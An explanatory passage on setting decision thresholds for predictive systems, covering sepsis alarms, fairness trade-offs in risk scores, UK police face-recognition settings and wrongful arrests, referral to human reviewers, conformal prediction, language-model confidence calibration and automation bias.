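| Busy day | 60%, 50%, 40% | 30%, 25%, 20% | 1.5 |

The last column treats the lowest risk visited as if it were the threshold H/(H + B). Sepsis is as dangerous on the busy day as on the quiet one, but the implied ratio of H to B differs by a factor of more than 12.

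On the quiet day, the third visit is not worth making, because the patient's 5% risk is below the hospital's 10% threshold. The better rule is to visit at most three patients, and only those above the threshold. On the busy day, three patients above the threshold get no visit. A second nurse could have visited them, finding 0.75 true cases and making 2.25 needless visits on average, for a net benefit of 0.75 − 2.25 ÷ 9 = 0.5 true cases.

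Staff can reasonably be more selective on a busy day, because visiting one patient then means not visiting another. But the resulting cut-off reflects the staffing budget rather than the harm of sepsis. If a manager permanently raises the alarm's cut-off to 35% to make the workload bearable, patients with a predicted risk of 20% to 30% no longer set it off, and the hospital loses its record of the staff shortage.

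A top-k rule needs only good discrimination. A badly calibrated score that ranks patients correctly picks the same three patients as a well-calibrated one would, but the nurse can't use it to decide when to stop, and the manager can't use it to work out how many patients above the threshold went without a visit.

### When the illness becomes rarer

Now suppose the share of admissions with the illness falls from 3% to 1%, while the alarm's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill. The alarm catches 60 of them and also goes off for 990 of the other 9,900, so its PPV drops from about 16% to about 6%. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit falls from 72 true cases per 10,000 admissions to 60 − 990 ÷ 9 = −50, so the hospital would be better off without the alarm. Staff may not notice, because the number of alarms falls only from 1,150 to 1,050.

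The hospital can correct for this without retraining the model if patients with the illness and patients without it each still look as they did before. It multiplies the odds of each predicted risk by the new odds of illness divided by the old odds, (1/99) ÷ (3/97), or about 0.33. A patient with a score of 10% then has a true risk of about 3.5%, and the hospital should act on scores above about 25%.

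This correction does not help if the patients look different. In a bad flu season, many people without sepsis have a fever and a fast pulse. If specificity drops to 80% while 3% of patients still have sepsis, false alarms double to 1,940 and the PPV falls to about 8%. The base rate has not changed, so the hospital has to test the alarm again on current patients. Hospitals also differ from each other in both their base rates and how their patients look, which helps explain why four health systems needed different cut-offs for the same sepsis model.

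### One threshold for two groups

Base rates also differ between groups at the same time and place. Suppose a court uses a calibrated score to decide whom to jail before trial. Everyone has either a 50% or a 10% risk of rearrest if released, and the court jails those above 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored at 50% | 500 | 100 |
| People scored at 10% | 500 | 900 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 30% | 14% |
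| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 6% |

The false positive rate here is the share of people held among those who would not have been rearrested. It is six times as high in group A, although a given score corresponds to the same probability of rearrest in both groups.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups.

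Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both claims could be true. For any yes-or-no label, with base rate p,

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the label produces no false positives.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three demands: calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases. Call the average score y for true cases and x for non-cases. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = (1 − y)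 × p ÷ (1 − p). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only if y is 1 and x is 0. All three demands can therefore be met only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The case for a single threshold is that it treats people with the same risk alike and gives the highest net benefit if errors do the same harm in both groups. To raise group B's false positive rate to group A's, the court would have to jail about 286 more people with a 10% risk, about 257 of whom would never have been rearrested. Nobody in group A would gain from this. The court could instead lower group A's rate, but it would then release people in group A while holding people in group B with the same 50% risk.

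One argument against a single threshold is that a score calibrated to arrests is not necessarily calibrated to crimes, just as Epic's billing codes recorded billing rather than sepsis. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents have more recorded arrests for the same behaviour. Another argument is that the rule H/(H + B) itself gives different thresholds if a wrongful detention does more harm in one group, for instance because more of its members would lose their jobs over it. Critics also object that innocent people in group A bear most of the harm from a policy meant to protect everyone, and that past discrimination may have produced the difference in base rates.

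A single threshold is easier to justify when the scores are calibrated in each group against a trustworthy record and errors do similar harm. Each condition needs checking, and the face-recognition software that British police use for database searches does not meet the first.

### The similarity setting in a face search

Police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored photographs of people they have arrested. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. One setting limits the length of the list, which is a top-k rule, and another sets the minimum similarity score for a face to appear on it.

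*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) tested the software from the German company Cognitec that is used to search the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 photographs. With no minimum score, the top match was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. These searches were all for people who were in the database. If the person is not there, every face on the list is wrong, and only a minimum score can produce an empty list.

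| Minimum score | Right person found, if in database | False match, if not in database | White subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

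The last four columns break down the false-match rate by the group of the person in the picture. If half of all searches are for people in the database, lowering the setting from 0.85 to 0.80 adds between one and two false matches for each extra correct match, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 adds about 65.

The base rate matters here too. At a threshold of 0.70, if half of the people sought are in the database, about 75% of the searches that return a match include the right person. If only a tenth are, the share is about 25%.

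The differences between groups at 0.80 are in false-match rates among people who were not in the database, so a difference in base rates cannot explain them, and they are not a case of the impossibility result. The software separates some groups' faces less well than others', and a better algorithm could narrow the gap.

Press reports often give the disparity as a ratio, which needs careful interpretation. At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, but the rate for white women was only 0.1%, so a few more false matches among them would change the ratio substantially. At 0.70, the ratio was below 5, although the gap in percentage points was far wider than at 0.80.

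Results also differed between groups at a high setting. At 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian subjects, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects who were in the database.

A false match puts someone whose photograph police already hold at risk, not the person in the crime-scene picture. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people who would be falsely matched if the pictures searched had the same mix as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the false top matches, though they account for only about 7% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. White men would make up 29% of the false top matches and account for 69% of arrests.

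Matching faces is harder in police use than in the laboratory test. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage, and the real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test database. If false matches grew in proportion to database size, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. The growth is unlikely to be that regular, but the test rates can't be taken as the rates in police use. The test also didn't include the officers who review the matches.

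### How British police set the threshold

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then raised the minimum score for a potential match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a police inspectorate's report of November 2026, dates both the council's notice of the increase and the reversal to November 2024.

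The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's good pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses fewer than 2% of correct matches and removes more than 90% of false ones. Correct matches score lower on blurred footage, so the police could have lost a much larger share of them. To find out, the forces would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many led to the offender. They may not have had the records to do so, since the inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

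The NPCC and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, would not tell Wilding and Boffey which setting is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a setting of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database gave a false match.

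Police disclose more about live face recognition, which uses different software to scan passers-by in the street. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both use a minimum score of 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. ID Tech reported that an earlier National Physical Laboratory test found no false matches at that setting, but a significant excess of false matches for Black people at 0.58 and below. Scores from different products are not comparable, so 0.64 on one system may be stricter than 0.80 on another.

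Police defend the lower setting on the grounds that a match is only a lead. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer both examine every potential match, that they always look for corroboration before acting, and that no decision is based on a match alone. It has also bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

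This argument is reasonable, because looking at a photograph does little harm and the threshold for it can therefore be low. But it works only if officers do not treat the lead as grounds for arrest, and the inspectors found that they did not always corroborate matches first. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as finding a small number of cases in which over-reliance "led to inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

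### When a match stands in for corroboration

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he says he had never visited, and a search of the national database had matched his photograph to CCTV footage of the burglar. Police held him for more than nine hours. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that he offered evidence that he was in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, and that he thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him. His photograph was in the database only because of a 2021 arrest that had led to no charge.

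Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but deny that the arrest was unlawful. They say the arrest was based on the officers' own visual comparison of Choudhury with the footage, and that racial profiling played no part. In *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, White quotes the force as saying that the technology provided intelligence but "did not determine the arrest". The force had told Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the software.

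Even on the police account, the comparison was weak corroboration. The software had searched millions of photographs for a face like the burglar's, so an innocent man it selected would probably also look like him to an officer. In the earlier example, a search returns the offender and ten innocent people, so each has a 9% chance of being the offender. If an officer's glance ruled out nine of the innocent people, the chance for each remaining person would rise to 50%. If they looked so much like the offender that the officer ruled out only five, it would rise to just 17%. EU law requires a second person to check some biometric matches, but a second look at the same two pictures has the same weakness. Asking where Choudhury had been that day would have tested the match independently.

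The same objection applies to a line-up held after a match. In 2025 the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, was looking for a man who had sold a stolen car, and its face recognition software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Investigators then put his photograph in a line-up for the buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition decided the arrest, but the line-up is the only other investigative step that Reason could identify.

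The American Civil Liberties Union, which has sued over a similar Jacksonville-area arrest, argues that such line-ups are tainted from the start. The software selected the suspect's photograph because it resembles the offender, and police then choose the other photographs because they resemble the suspect. A witness who picks the face most like the offender's will therefore tend to pick the suspect, guilty or not.

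A judge asked to approve an arrest may not learn that software was involved. Police in Kentucky accused Alain Vizcay Osorio of check fraud. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective wrote in his signed complaint only that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools". Diario Judicial dates the arrest to January 2025, while ID Tech reported 2024.

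Detroit police no longer make arrests based solely on a face match, or on a line-up generated from one. Detroit changed its rules after two wrongful arrests. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her from a line-up drawn from a face search. The new rule applies even though a judge dismissed her suit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*).

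## Letting the model abstain and refer cases to people

Detroit's rule bars arrests based on a face match alone, so a person has to investigate every match, however high its score. A hospital with 10,000 admissions cannot have a doctor check every output of its model, but it can accept the model's output in clear cases and have the model abstain on doubtful ones, which then go to a doctor. Engineers call this the **reject option**, and C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

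### Two thresholds instead of one

The invented hospital has so far used a single threshold of 10%. To add referral as a third choice, it has to put the cost of a review on the same scale as the costs of the two errors. Suppose a missed case costs 9, a needless treatment costs 1, and a doctor's review costs 0.3 in time and delay. Suppose also, for now, that the doctor is always right. For a patient who is ill with probability p, the expected costs are:

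- 1 − p for treating automatically
- 9p for leaving the patient alone
- 0.3 for referring the patient

Treating costs less than referring if 1 − p < 0.3, so the hospital should treat automatically when the risk is above 70%. Not treating costs less than referring if 9p < 0.3, or p is below about 3.3%. The hospital should refer everyone in between. Referral saves the most at a risk of 10%, where either automatic decision costs 0.9. If a review cost more than 0.9, referral would never be worthwhile and the hospital would need only one threshold.

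In the simplest version of Chow's rule, either kind of error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, so the thresholds on the predicted probability of a positive case are c and 1 − c. When c is 0.2, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a positive label above 80%, a negative label below 20% and a referral in between. The same reasoning works for any set of losses. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states formally that the best policy is to refer a case once the expected loss from the model's own decision reaches the loss from referral.

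Chow assumed that the probabilities are known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly if the estimates are far off. For the hospital, the worst errors are in the lowest scores. If a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 2%, nobody looks at her.

Doctors also make mistakes. If a reviewing doctor treats a share s of the ill patients and a share f of the others, the expected loss from a referral is 0.3 + 9(1 − s)p + f(1 − p), so a narrower range of risks is worth referring.

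| Ill patients the doctor treats | Other patients the doctor treats | Refer if the risk is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.3% and 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.9% and 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 5.5% and 22% |
| 60% | 10% | 7.3% and 13% |
| 40% | 10% | (never refer) |

The upper threshold moves most, because wrongly sending an ill patient away does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy one. A patient with a 50% risk is better off being treated automatically than seeing a doctor who misses one case in five.

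The patients flagged by the hospital's alarm have an average risk of 16%. Treating all 1,150 of them without review gives a total loss of 970, one unit for each false alarm. A perfect reviewer reduces the loss to 345, and one who treats 80% of the ill and 10% of the others reduces it to 766. If the reviewer treats only 60% of the ill, the loss rises to 1,090, so the hospital would do better to skip the review.

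These figures assume the doctor is equally reliable with every patient. If cases that are hard for the model are also hard for doctors, the range is narrower still. It narrows further if seeing the model's score makes reviewers less careful.

### Errors among the cases the model answers

A hospital may find it easier to name an error rate it can tolerate than to put a cost on each review. A **risk-coverage curve** plots the error rate among the cases a model answers (the risk) against the share of cases it answers (the coverage). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains how to draw one. A tester keeps the cases in which the model is most confident, sets the rest aside, and calculates the error rate among those kept, then repeats this for every coverage level. The error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases if its confidence is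 informative, and stays flat if its confidence is random.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. The test used 1,273 medical exam questions with four options each. Three of the models show how much can change when a model answers only if its probability is at least 90%:

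| | Error rate if it answers everything | Share answered at 90% or above | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 11.7% | 69% | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 10.9% | 77% | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B | 32.3% | 16% | 3.0% |

With this cut-off, JEV would pass 396 questions to a person, including 134 of the 149 it got wrong. Kev 4B was the least accurate model in the study, but on the few questions where it gave a high probability, it was almost as reliable as Luna Decisions. Solar Decide Flash was wrong on 12.8% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 90% or more, so a cut-off that suits one model can be dangerous for another.

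Even JEV might not satisfy a hospital that wants an error rate below 2%. It made 15 errors in 877 answers, which is compatible with a true rate from 1.0% to 2.8%. JEV can also give different probabilities for the same question. Over three runs, the probability of its chosen answer was identical for only 45% of questions. The changes were small on average, but a case near the cut-off could go to a doctor on one run and not on the next.

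Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. For example, if the most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at an error rate of 100%. A hospital mainly needs the part of the curve near the coverage it intends to use. It should also plot missed cases and false alarms separately, because a model can have a low overall error rate and still miss most sick patients.

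### Sets of labels with a guarantee

**Split conformal prediction** turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model:

1. Divide the labelled cases into two parts and build the model on one of them.
2. Run the model on the other part, the calibration set, and give each case a score for how wrong the model was. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
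3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new case, output every label that would score q or less. With the score above, these are the labels with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration patients, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the output includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with a 5% risk gets the label "not ill" and one with an 85% risk gets "ill". A patient with a 40% risk gets both labels, which the hospital can treat as a referral.

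The guarantee depends on the new patient and the 99 others being *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but it gives more patients both labels.

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so a method that covers 95% of 800 younger patients and 70% of 200 older ones meets it. A method that outputs "not ill" for everyone in the invented hospital also meets it, because it is right for 97% of patients, even though it is wrong for all 300 who are ill. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual patient without assumptions about the data.

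The hospital can get a guarantee for each group it names in advance, such as patients who are ill and patients who are not, by calibrating on each group separately. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so the coverage from one small set can differ noticeably from the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage for a particular set. With 99 patients, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 999, between 88% and 92%.

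The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients. Suppose the hospital calibrates in summer so that the output includes "not ill" for 90% of the patients without sepsis. In the bad flu season described earlier, the share could drop to 80%. The outputs would look the same as before, so the hospital would discover the problem only by checking new cases with known outcomes.

With 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of the automatic decisions may be right. An output with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors are among patients who get a single label. If 600 of 1,000 patients get both labels and the other 400 include 100 errors, coverage is 90%, but 25% of the automatic decisions are wrong. A hospital that acts on single labels therefore still needs the risk-coverage curve.

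*Conformal Risk Control* (Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss. The user chooses a loss that never increases as the output becomes more cautious, such as the share of a tumour that falls outside the outline drawn on a scan. The method finds a setting that keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit. This guarantee, too, holds only on average and depends on exchangeability.

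### Referring to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rule for a perfect reviewer depends only on how uncertain the model is. **Learning to defer** also accounts for how well the reviewer handles each kind of case. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about a patient with chest pain and about another with a rash. If the doctor on duty is right about 95% of chest pain cases and 65% of rashes, the system should refer the chest pain and decide the rash itself.

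The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains the model and the referral rule together. The model can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly, which should help most when training data is scarce. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient looks. That is a good reason to refer a case, but the system has to predict when the information will matter without having it.

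Training a model to defer requires the reviewers' own decisions on cases with known outcomes, which are slow to collect. Suppose a nurse recognises 80% of ill patients. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 60 ill patients, which means nearly 400 alarms at a PPV of 16%. If ten nurses share 1,150 alarms a year, this takes more than three years, and by then some of the nurses will have left. The hospital would also have only one overall figure for each nurse, but training the model requires data on which kinds of case each nurse is good at.

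Researchers have tried to reduce this burden. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) has the system choose which cases to ask an expert about, so that it needs fewer expert opinions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) estimates where experts would agree and lets the model abstain there. This makes sense if the recorded outcomes are less trustworthy than the experts, but experts can agree on a mistake.

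Some systems choose which of several reviewers should handle a case. In one test, the method in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sent images to the experts better suited to them. The paper simulated these experts by adding errors to human labels, so the result does not show how well the method would work with real reviewers.

### Confidence stated by language models

A hospital could apply any of these methods to a language model by asking it for a percentage confidence with each answer. These percentages tend to be too high, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, their stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34%, but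 the true chance of being right was below 10%. On easy questions, their stated confidence tended to be too low.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Higher accuracy also lowers the Brier score, so differences between models are not purely differences in calibration.

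Calibration also varies by subject. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13 for GPT-4o. By specialty, it ranged from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A single confidence cut-off would therefore let through more errors in some specialties than in others.

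Overconfidence harms a referral rule most when nearly all the model's confidence scores are high. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which used the Chinese nursing licence exam, GPT-4o gave 232 of 237 answers a confidence score of 8 or more. Referring the other five to a person would have caught 4 of its 71 errors.

Models given an explicit way to abstain often don't use it. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option in 38% of cases and GPT-5 in 19%. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all the clinical details, so a model might reasonably have chosen the closest remaining answer.

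GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o for a hospital that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to refer to people. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. When the correct option was present, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 81%.

Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to much harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave the 87 problems that remained after checks an average chance of 62%, but solved only nine (10%). Its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other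 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but they show that a model's percentages can be badly wrong and still help people decide which cases to refer first.

Some providers also disclose the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested, although the difference for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against 0.10). Tahermazandarani and colleagues, however, could not obtain these probabilities for GPT-5.

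### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to find doubtful answers is to ask the model the same question many times and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. *Semantic entropy* measures this disagreement after grouping the answers by meaning, since free text can express one diagnosis in many ways. *HalluScan* (2026) defines it as −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is zero if 20 answers all mean pneumonia, and 0.56 if 15 mean pneumonia and 5 mean heart failure.

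Agreement among a model's repeated answers predicts correctness, but often weakly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the test with a known version and again found high agreement with low accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may have a lower error rate.

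Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which makes errors rarer. But when errors do occur, agreement among a model's repeated answers is less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, but in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match.

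*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated in every sample do not become rarer as models get larger. According to Althoubi's summary of the study, semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88, but repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A hospital that referred only cases with conflicting answers would send none of the repeated errors to a doctor.

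A second model can catch some of the errors that the first model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better detection after adding signals from inside another model, because different models often repeat different errors. The second model is only a partly independent check, though. Ding found that GPT models and the smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

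## How reliance on automation produces errors

A person who has seen a model's answer is only a partly independent check on it. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and industrial control rooms long before hospitals had predictive models. They distinguish **omission errors**, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from **commission errors**, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

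*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes automation bias as the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Complacency, a closely related term, means that people who supervise an automated system detect faults less well than people who do the same job by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention, and reports both in experts as well as novices.

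### Attention goes elsewhere

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

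After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring the system was their only task, participants noticed malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine was constant. This suggests that people with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working without them. A nurse with six patients is in the same position, because she always has something more pressing to do than watch a patient whose alarm is silent.

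Giving someone no task other than monitoring only partly solves the problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, cites older research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. The sessions in the flight experiment lasted no longer than that, so its good results for monitoring alone may not hold for a whole shift. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

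### Students with an imperfect aid

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that did most to establish automation bias. It compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Skitka reports in *Automation*, written for NASA, that eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and reset gauges that entered a red zone.

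Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
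| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the second group's total after subtracting the two figures above it.)

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by checking the gauges or map. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

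The aid still raised the overall score by five points because it was usually right. On these figures, it increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was wrong. If students had kept treating it the same way, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong in about one in five events. But they might have been more careful with a worse aid, since students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

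Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these results well, because the students failed to check it even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

### Pilots and the engine-fire warning

Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a simulation, who have little at stake and no training to fall back on. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) tested pilots in a simulator with an engine fire. The electronic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots with the electronic checklist followed this advice despite contrary cockpit indicators, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

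In the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights in modern cockpits, with a false engine-fire warning among the events. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a warning alone, but would reduce its power to idle. They had made an error by their own standard, and an airline that relied on a survey of its pilots would have wrongly predicted how they would respond.

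Mosier and colleagues found that some pilots also remembered evidence that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they were likely to report the indications they would have expected to see alongside the warning. If an organisation audits its reviewers by asking them afterwards whether they checked, an honest reviewer may say yes and be mistaken. A record of which screens the reviewer opened is better evidence.

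According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors. This may be because they had spent longer using equipment that nearly always worked.

### The cost of checking

Checking a machine's output takes time, and most checks find nothing. In the invented hospital, the alarm does not sound for 8,850 of the 10,000 patients, and 120 of these are ill. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and catches 70% of the ill patients, checking all 8,850 takes 1,475 hours and finds 84 of them, or about one for every 18 hours of work. A nurse who stops checking may never learn what she missed. As the alarm improves, it misses fewer ill patients, so each one takes longer to find and stopping seems more reasonable.

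Checking the computer's output can also cancel out its benefit. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

She also points out that an organisation often installs a machine because it decides better or faster than its staff, and then asks the same staff to make sure it decides correctly. If the machine uses more information than a person can take in, no one can repeat its reasoning in the time available. The staff can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, so they will accept a wrong answer if it is plausible.

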